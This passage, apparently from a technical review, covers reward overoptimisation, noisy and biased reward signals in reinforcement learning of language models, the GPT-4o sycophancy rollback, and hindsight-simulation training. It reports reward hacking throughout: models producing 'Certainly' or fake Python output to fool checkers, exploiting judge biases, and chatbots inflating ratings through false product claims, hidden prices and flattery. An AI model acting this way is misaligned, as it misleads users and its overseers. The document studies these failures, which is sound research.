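Overoptimisation can also happen when labels contain no random error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human evaluators with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. In every comparison, they labelled the answer with the higher gold model score as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised against the smaller models, and used the gold model to measure true quality.

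The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it closely followed

gold score = d(a − bd), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The constant a describes the initial gain and b describes the later damage. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d), fitted better.

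Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't make overoptimisation noticeably worse. A KL penalty only stopped training earlier on the same curve, at least in this setup.

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because under that assumption true quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep raising the score as answers get longer, and the policy will then write answers longer than any that evaluators compared.

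Developers can correct some of these mistakes by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. This works if evaluators recognise that the answers are too long, but if they also prefer longer answers, their labels will repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't measure the effect of this shared bias, because the gold model was both the evaluator and the definition of quality. With human evaluators, approval could keep rising while true utility fell.

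### How predictable is the decline?

In later experiments, the damage was harder to predict from the amount of label noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on comparisons with different fractions of the labels reversed at random. It then treated one model at a time as the true standard and optimised against the others.

True scores hardly declined under best-of-N sampling when the standard was the model trained on unaltered labels, but they declined for nearly all the other models when the standard was a model trained with 15% of labels reversed. Reward models with similar accuracy on test comparisons could also lead to quite different results. Across all the pairs, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.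 Accuracy is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't show whether a policy will exploit the remaining errors.

In the normal example, true quality can improve steadily or decline immediately, depending on how the error relates to quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a rise followed by a fall is characteristic of a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, depending on the conditions. A developer who sees quality improve at low optimisation pressure therefore can't assume that it will keep improving or that it must eventually fall.

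*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons. The formula that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods well. A correction for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. When a model supplies its own rewards, its errors can be correlated with its confidence. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that training then reinforces the model's confident mistakes.

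### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update partly to user feedback. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

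Under the small-pressure formula, a new signal can have this effect even with a fairly small weight. Covariances add up, so the effect of a combined reward is the weighted sum of the effects of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than corrections and user feedback scores them 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gap is −0.14, and training reduces agreement. With weights of 60% and 40%, the gap is +0.02, and training increases agreement, even though neither signal has become more biased.

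OpenAI's "early assessment" was that user feedback and the update's other changes, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data, may each have contributed to the problem in combination with the others. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It also says thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

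The checks before release had a weakness similar to that of the training signal. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it. If users tend to approve of being agreed with, a trial that measures their approval will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that training does.

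In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would reduce sycophancy if users come to regret flattering advice. But if they are just as pleased with it months later, their long-term ratings will have the same covariance with agreement, and training on them will amplify the bias in the same way.

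## Reinforcement learning with a reward that errs

The harm that wrong ratings do to a policy is hard to measure when nobody knows for certain how good the policy's advice was. Researchers have therefore mostly studied this on tasks that a program can check, such as sums and short pieces of code. They deliberately add errors to the checker's results, train a language model on the altered results, and test the model with the unaltered checker.

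The checker gives an answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

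A buyer who calls advice good or bad after a month gives the same kind of yes-or-no signal, so the mathematics of random errors also applies to human evaluators. The experiments on systematic errors are harder to apply to people. They show how a given pattern of errors affects training, but the researchers chose the patterns, and human errors may follow different ones.

### The sign and size of J

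Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors change the course of training. Let FP be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer. Let FN be the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong answer with probability FP. The difference is

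J = 1 − FP − FN.

Suppose a share c of the model's answers are correct. The average reward is FP + Jc, and subtracting it from what each kind of answer earns gives

- correct answers: (1 − FN) − (FP + Jc) = J(1 − c)
- wrong answers: FP − (FP + Jc) = −Jc.

GRPO divides both by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, which is always positive. The sign of J therefore sets the direction of learning. If J is positive, correct answers have the higher average advantage and become more common. If J is negative, wrong answers have the higher average advantage and become more common. If J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and accuracy drifts.

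The size of J affects the speed. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of c = k × (J / σ) × c²(1 − c)²,

where k depends on the learning rate. (A model that never gets a question right has c = 0 and can't improve on it, whatever J is.)

If an evaluator calls 20% of bad advice good and 30% of good advice bad, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3, or 0.5. If half of the policy's advice is good, the average reward is 0.45 and σ is about 0.5. Good advice then has an average advantage of about +0.5 and bad advice about −0.5, compared with +1 and −1 from an evaluator who never errs. The policy improves half as fast, which fits Rad and colleagues' estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

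By the same formula, the slowdown grows as the policy improves, from about threefold when 90% of the advice is good to ninefold at 99%. An evaluator who never errs gives a nearly perfect policy almost identical rewards, so σ is very small, and dividing by it magnifies the rare failures. The noisy evaluator still rejects 30% of the good advice, which keeps σ large.

If J is positive and training continues for long enough, the theory predicts the same final accuracy as with no errors, much as a classifier can learn the correct rule when fewer than half of its labels are wrong at random. Rad and colleagues tested the theory on about 10,000 Python problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 12.8% of new problems before training:

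| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Learning reversed where the theory predicted. False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The formula predicts this for a model that is usually wrong, because σ depends on the kind of error. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, learning is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives, because every reward then goes to a correct answer.

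Each run lasted 1,410 steps, so the table doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. Either way, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a worse model. More training may not help if the developer uses a KL penalty, as is common in RLHF. The policy then settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the starting policy, and a smaller J leaves it closer to the start.

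A developer who knows the error rates can replace each reward with (reward − FP) / J. For the evaluator with rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this turns a 1 into 1.6 and a 0 into −0.4, which average to 1 for good advice and 0 for bad. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used this correction to train agents that operate a computer. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had finished its task, and Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the model's error rates on tasks with known results. Agents trained on the corrected rewards succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often, on average, than agents trained on the raw ones. But the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so it can't change which of two behaviours a given evaluator rewards more. Some of the gain may come from larger training updates.

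### Random flips in practice

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model can still learn when many of its rewards are wrong. They trained models on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, where J is 0.2, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

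Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0% with only 30% of questions reversed. J was 0.4, so the model should have learned slowly, but a positive J did not guarantee learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning ability before training.

The Qwen result may also be weaker evidence about noise than it seems. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. Its accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before declining. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning that the model learned earlier. If so, a model can do well on this test with very little information about which answers are right.

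The model may even have seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a related Qwen model reconstructed 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

How the flips are arranged matters too. Lv and colleagues reversed the reward for every answer to a question at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why a model can tolerate this. Reversing a whole group of rewards turns each advantage A into exactly −A. If it happens with probability p, the average is

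(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A,

and 1 − 2p is J when both error rates equal p. Each group therefore ranks its answers either correctly or exactly backwards, and correct rankings are more common if p is below one half.

Errors that affect single answers can change the ranking within a group. Lv and colleagues expected such errors to do little more than slow training, but Plesner and colleagues found them more harmful in a test on Python problems. Reversing 10% of the rewards lowered the best score from 0.90 to 0.89 when they reversed whole groups, and to 0.86 when they reversed single answers. They ran the single-answer version only twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Reversing single answers is the closer match to random human error, because a careless buyer gets one rating wrong, not a whole group.

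With whole-group reversals at rates up to 20%, scores late in training stayed within a point of the noise-free score. The drop was about 2 points at a 30% reversal rate and much larger at 40% and above. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could cancel over repeated passes. A developer who reuses stored human ratings repeats the same errors on every pass. Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases.

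### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four answers to each question. The checker had the correct result, but the researchers made it reject some correct answers or accept some wrong ones according to a feature of the answer. The table gives the share of new sums that each model got right after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

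| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
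| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers with the formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then improved as usual. A checker that rejected every answer in English gave almost no rewards at first, but even this only caused a longer delay. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

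These scores count only whether the sum is right, so they may understate the harm false negatives do in other tasks. They ignore the language of the answer, for example, but an English speaker has little use for advice in Chinese. If buyers mark down good advice for admitting uncertainty, a policy can recover its ratings by leaving the uncertainty out. And if evaluators reject everything on some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from and can't improve on that subject.

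Systematic false positives did lasting damage. With the "Certainly" rule, the models learned to start their answers with that word. Once the checker accepted everything, all the advantages were zero, so the models' arithmetic stopped improving well short of what they could have reached, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Accepting near misses also led to a plateau, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer.

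With the "python" rule, the models collapsed. They learned to write what looked like a Python program and then make up its output. Qwen ended at 0.6%, far below where it started.

The theory of random errors can't explain this collapse. The checker still accepted every correct answer, so the false-negative rate was zero and J could never fall below zero. But the theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to earn a reward, and it doesn't account for the fact that models learn whole styles of answering. Early in training, ordinary step-by-step arithmetic earned a reward only about a fifth of the time, while an answer containing "python" always earned one. That probably led the models to answer in code, and those answers were nearly always wrong.

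The results with a less reliable error support this explanation. When the checker accepted only 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", training was much slower but the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they didn't exploit the word at all, presumably because correct arithmetic soon became the better way to earn a reward.

Using the unaltered checker at one step in ten made the plateaus more like delays. Preventing the collapse required using it at every other step, and the models usually kept the rewarded habit while learning to combine it with correct arithmetic.

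### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

According to Egashira and colleagues, one word caused a plateau and another a collapse because different behaviour came with each word. They measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage of answers containing the trigger, calculated with true rewards instead of the faulty ones.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The advantage is then +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If 70% of the answers containing some phrase are correct, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If only 30% are, it is −0.4.

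The other predictor is how often the trigger appears before training. To test both, Egashira and colleagues picked 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's starting answers. They trained a separate model for each one, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Sums correct after training |
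|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of normal working. Rewarding them led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct arithmetic. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions given to the model, which learned to repeat those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rare enough to fade as the model learned to do the arithmetic.

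The covariance theorem in the previous section gives the condition under which training makes a feature more common. A feature's conditional advantage indicates whether the behaviour that spreads with it is useful. If confident advice tends to be worse, as in the best-of-100 example, evaluators who reward confidence reward a feature with a negative conditional advantage.

Even the "frequent" phrases appeared in only about one answer in eight. For "reason step by", the checker would at first have accepted roughly 14% of wrong answers, which gives a J of about 0.86, a good score. OLMo still reached 89.7% when the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers at random.

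Reducing the checker's error rate can make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the correct value or only those below it. The checker gave fewer false positives at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Errors on both sides had left the models' answers near the correct value, while errors on one side seem to have pushed them away from it.

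The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that rule had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which had caused only a plateau in the other two models, made this one collapse at almost every tolerance tried. It could probably produce nearly correct answers from the start, so it could earn the reward without learning to get the sums exactly right. A developer therefore can't tell how dangerous an error is by studying the evaluator alone.

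### Errors that a policy cannot trigger

Some systematic errors depend on the question and not on what the policy writes. If an answer key has a wrong entry, for example, the policy can't choose to be asked that question more often. Gupta and Joshi find that such errors either gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm. In one of the studies they cite, weak tests that let wrong programs through raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

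Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a larger drop in accuracy. They replaced correct entries in a maths answer key with wrong answers the model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

Applying the formula for J to one question at a time helps explain the damage. If the key's answer to a question is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so FN is 1 and J equals −FP. J is then negative whenever the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer. If 10% of the key is wrong, J can be close to 1 on the other questions and high on average while training pushes the model in the wrong direction on that 10%. The same happens in cases where most evaluators make the same mistake, which also keep a classifier's error from falling below a certain level.

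The training reward did not indicate that the answer key was wrong. It was 149% higher with the entirely wrong key than with the correct one, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

Earlier work reported that models learn almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked the wrong key and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the remaining disagreement over whether faulty rewards are "good enough" or "destructive" arises because studies look at different kinds of error. They argue that the harm depends less on how often an evaluator errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

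The distinction between random and exploitable errors is well supported for small models doing maths and code, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. There is also no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot can trigger an error in the ratings of its advice. Buyers who never learn that a television was overpriced will overrate the advice to buy it. The chatbot can't choose which product they ask about, but it can choose whether to mention a cheaper television. A policy can therefore learn to produce this false positive by leaving the cheaper one out.

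### From checkers to people

Zhu and Kang also provide the most direct evidence on real human mistakes. They took 600 questions from a widely used dataset in which people had written database queries as the correct answers. Of these, 372 (62%) turned out to contain errors. Models trained on the original answers were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on corrected ones. A method designed to correct for random errors didn't reliably help. These were mistakes in writing an answer key, though, and people who judge finished outputs may make different ones.

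Lv and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained reward models on human ratings of chatbot answers and stopped the training at different points, so that the models agreed with people on 85%, 75% or 65% of new comparisons. Policies trained with the first two were almost equally good, differing by 4 points in net wins. The policy trained with the 65% model did clearly worse, losing to the best one by a net 25 points. Part of the reason may be that this reward model gave most answers similar scores, which leaves less for a policy to learn from.

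This suggests that a policy can tolerate some extra error in a reward model. The experiment treated the human ratings as correct, so it didn't test the effect of errors in them.

Model judges behave more like the dangerous checkers in the arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In several studies, policies learned to give answers with little or no content that a judge would still approve, and their true performance collapsed. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

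A judge's error rate can also rise during training. In one study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65% as training went on. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. When ratings take a month to arrive, each measurement takes at least another month.

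## What evaluators gain by seeing the outcome

An evaluator who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can distort the guess. The buyer who gave the television chat 5 out of 5 expected 8K because the chatbot had promised it. A policy trained on such ratings can score higher by raising expectations than by finding a better television. Liang and colleagues call the result a positive illusion, in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones. Waiting for the outcome should remove this bias, because the buyer no longer has to guess.

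Some evidence of the same problem comes from outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or take over decisions that depend on them. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The study doesn't show that these users had also given a thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer.

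In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension that asks people to rate a chat after it ends, and again when the extension detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. Over two weeks, eight people gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell (p = 0.045), which they attributed to checking other sources and going back over their options. The sample is very small, though, and asking people whether they would now rate a chat differently may itself have prompted some changes.

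### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues use two quantities to describe the problem. The foresight value of an output is the utility the customer expects after reading it. The hindsight value is the average utility when the customer's decision plays out in a model of the world that doesn't depend on the output.

Suppose the shop's data doesn't list a television's resolution, and one in five such televisions has 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0.

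| Chatbot's answer | Buyer's confidence that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | 95% | Buy | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| The resolution isn't listed | 20% | Don't buy | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value favours the false claim, and training on hindsight value favours the honest answer.

More formally, let z be the buyer's state of mind after the chat and s the relevant facts about the world. Let EU(s, z) be the buyer's expected utility given both. Then

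foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the buyer's beliefs
hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs.

The buyer's state of mind appears in both lines because the chat still affects what the buyer does. But under hindsight value, making the buyer optimistic benefits the chatbot only if the optimism leads to a better purchase.

### Training on simulated outcomes

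Real outcomes can take months to arrive, and it would be hard to justify letting people act on bad advice just to collect their ratings afterwards. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Unlike a model that predicts slow judgments directly, RLHS predicts only what happens and leaves the judging to an evaluator. In the shopping experiments it works like this:

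1. The chatbot talks to a customer who has a requirement, such as 8K. Only the chatbot can see the product data.
2. A simulated customer reads the chat and chooses one of three products or none.
3. The world model supplies the outcome. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns whether the chosen product meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets the full information.
4. The evaluator, who has also seen the chat, compares it with a chat from another shop and picks the more satisfactory one.
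5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

Training on immediate feedback skips the third step.

One language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator, so no human supplied any of the training feedback. The chatbots were smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

### Results with simulated and real shoppers

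The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use one.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
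| PPO, partial hindsight with a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average score was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at −1, so at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. PPO also did more harm than DPO. This fits the earlier finding that a biased signal does more harm when a policy optimises it harder, although the two methods differ in other ways.

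Partial hindsight brought the average above zero, so customers did somewhat better than if they had bought nothing. The weaker world model in the third row, which was the chatbot's own base model, simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the improvement remained. Liang and colleagues report the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and for advice on online courses.

The change in behaviour also carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

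In the study of real shoppers described earlier, the average rating among half of the 200 participants fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once buyers learned whether their product was suitable. The other half used a different chatbot, trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots had written their answers in advance. After the second rating, buyers could keep or return the product, and the regret rate was based on their choices.

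| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, so a shop that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, people who were more satisfied at first tended to end up with better purchases. For the other, Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between first ratings and how good the purchases turned out to be. An immediate rating seems to be more useful when the chatbot hasn't learned to inflate it.

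These differences are large, and the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across scenarios. But the study used only ten scenarios, each with its own prepared answers, so it is stronger evidence about how people react to these chats than about how the chatbots would do with other products.

### Limits of partial hindsight

People confirmed that the finished chatbot was better, but that doesn't show that their feedback would have trained it as well as the AI evaluator's did. Liang and colleagues checked the AI evaluator in a separate study, in which 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios. The AI's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

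This result is encouraging, but the test was small. A model that agreed with the majority in 80% of all scenarios would still match it in ten out of ten about 11% of the time. Matching the majority also doesn't show whether the majority was right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewards from an AI evaluator inherit its blind spots, and that a policy can learn to exploit them.

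One failure that Liang and colleagues report looks much like the overpriced television. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950 and Option B cost $770. Both had adjustable racks, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only Option A qualified, and the customer bought it.

The racks did adjust, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain. The purchase had a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81, and the customer lost $180 without knowing it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or lie about them. Oracle hindsight should reveal this, and in their simulations it aligned ratings with utility. But real buyers rarely learn much about the products they didn't buy, however long they wait.

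### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on what an evaluator loses by watching for a limited time. They define utility as a sum of rewards in successive periods, with each period counting γ times as much as the one before. If the reward in any period lies between r_min and r_max, and the evaluator sees N periods after the interaction, the difference in utility between two outputs is off by at most

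γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.9 per month and rewards range from 0 to 1, so total utility can't exceed 10. The largest possible error is then 9 for an evaluator who judges immediately and sees no later months, about 2.5 for one who waits a year, and about 0.06 for one who waits four years.

The theorem then applies this bound to the usual preference formula. If R_A and R_B are the utilities that the evaluator has seen from outputs A and B, in suitable units, the probability of preferring A lies in the range

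1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B ± bound)).

As N grows, the bound shrinks to zero and the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who has seen everything.

This evaluator still makes mistakes, but only random ones. If two outputs are equally good, the choice is a coin toss, and if one is much better, mistakes are rare. Now give the evaluator a taste for confident answers by adding a term h, the extra appeal of A's tone:

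1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B + h)).

Watching for longer doesn't change h. If two answers are equally good and h is 0.41, the evaluator prefers the confident one 60% of the time, whether they wait a day or ten years. In the earlier sycophancy example, strong optimisation with a preference of this size raised agreement from 20% of answers to 94%. The theorem therefore supports the claim that hindsight fixes errors caused by not having seen the future. It doesn't cover biased evaluators, and knowing the outcome can introduce new biases.

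*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the process that produces those mistakes is learnable, a sufficiently capable and robust agent will generalise in undesirable ways. Seeing the outcome helps by revealing some hidden facts, such as the television's resolution. But the customer still doesn't see the price of the dishwasher they didn't buy, and a capable policy can learn that customers don't notice it.

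### Errors in the world model

The theorem doesn't account for errors in simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2026) argue that RLHS works even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They reason that the world model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has nothing to gain by distorting them.

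That removes one kind of exploitable error and leaves another. Suppose a shop sells a $100 warranty that covers a $600 repair. The world model assumes that 30% of televisions break during the warranty, but the true figure is 5%. The average gain from buying the warranty is then

- simulated: 0.30 × 600 − 100 = +$80
- real: 0.05 × 600 − 100 = −$70.

Nothing the chatbot says can raise the world model's breakage rate, but recommending the warranty is enough to get a good simulated outcome. Training would therefore make the recommendation more common. Adding evaluators wouldn't help, since they would all see the same wrong outcomes.

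There was little chance of this in the shopping experiments, because the simulated outcome was mainly whether a product had a listed feature. That is much easier to get right than whether a television will break or a career change will work out. The good result with the weaker world model is therefore only modest evidence that RLHS works even with bad simulations. Liang and colleagues say that outcomes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

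Simulated people can also be wrong in consistent ways. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their behaviour barely more than feedback aimed at a different one. The models tended to drop the false belief after any feedback and solve the problem again. A simulated customer that did the same would be easier to correct than a real one, and a chatbot trained on it might learn that a brief correction is always enough.

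Developers can look for such errors by comparing simulations with real conversations. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) does this with several simulators, each built on a different model, and uses the mismatches to improve the description of the user. Using several models should expose the quirks of any one model, but it will work less well for errors the models share, and language models share many.

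### Forecasts scored against events

Some training targets need no opinion about the outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast news events, with rewards that depended only on what happened. The model reads articles published before a cut-off date and gives a probability p that some event will occur. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

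y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If the true probability is q, a forecast of p gets an average reward of q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, the average reward is −0.61 for a forecast of 70% and −0.93 for a forecast of 95%. The model therefore can't increase its average reward by sounding more certain than it should, whereas it could with an evaluator who likes confidence.

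Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on later events, including 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and result, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Lower values are better for both.

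| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The untrained model was barely better than always answering 50%. Taking the median of seven forecasts improved the Brier score only slightly, which suggests that most of the model's error was not random variation between its answers. Training on outcomes improved the score much more, and the model then outperformed one seven times its size.

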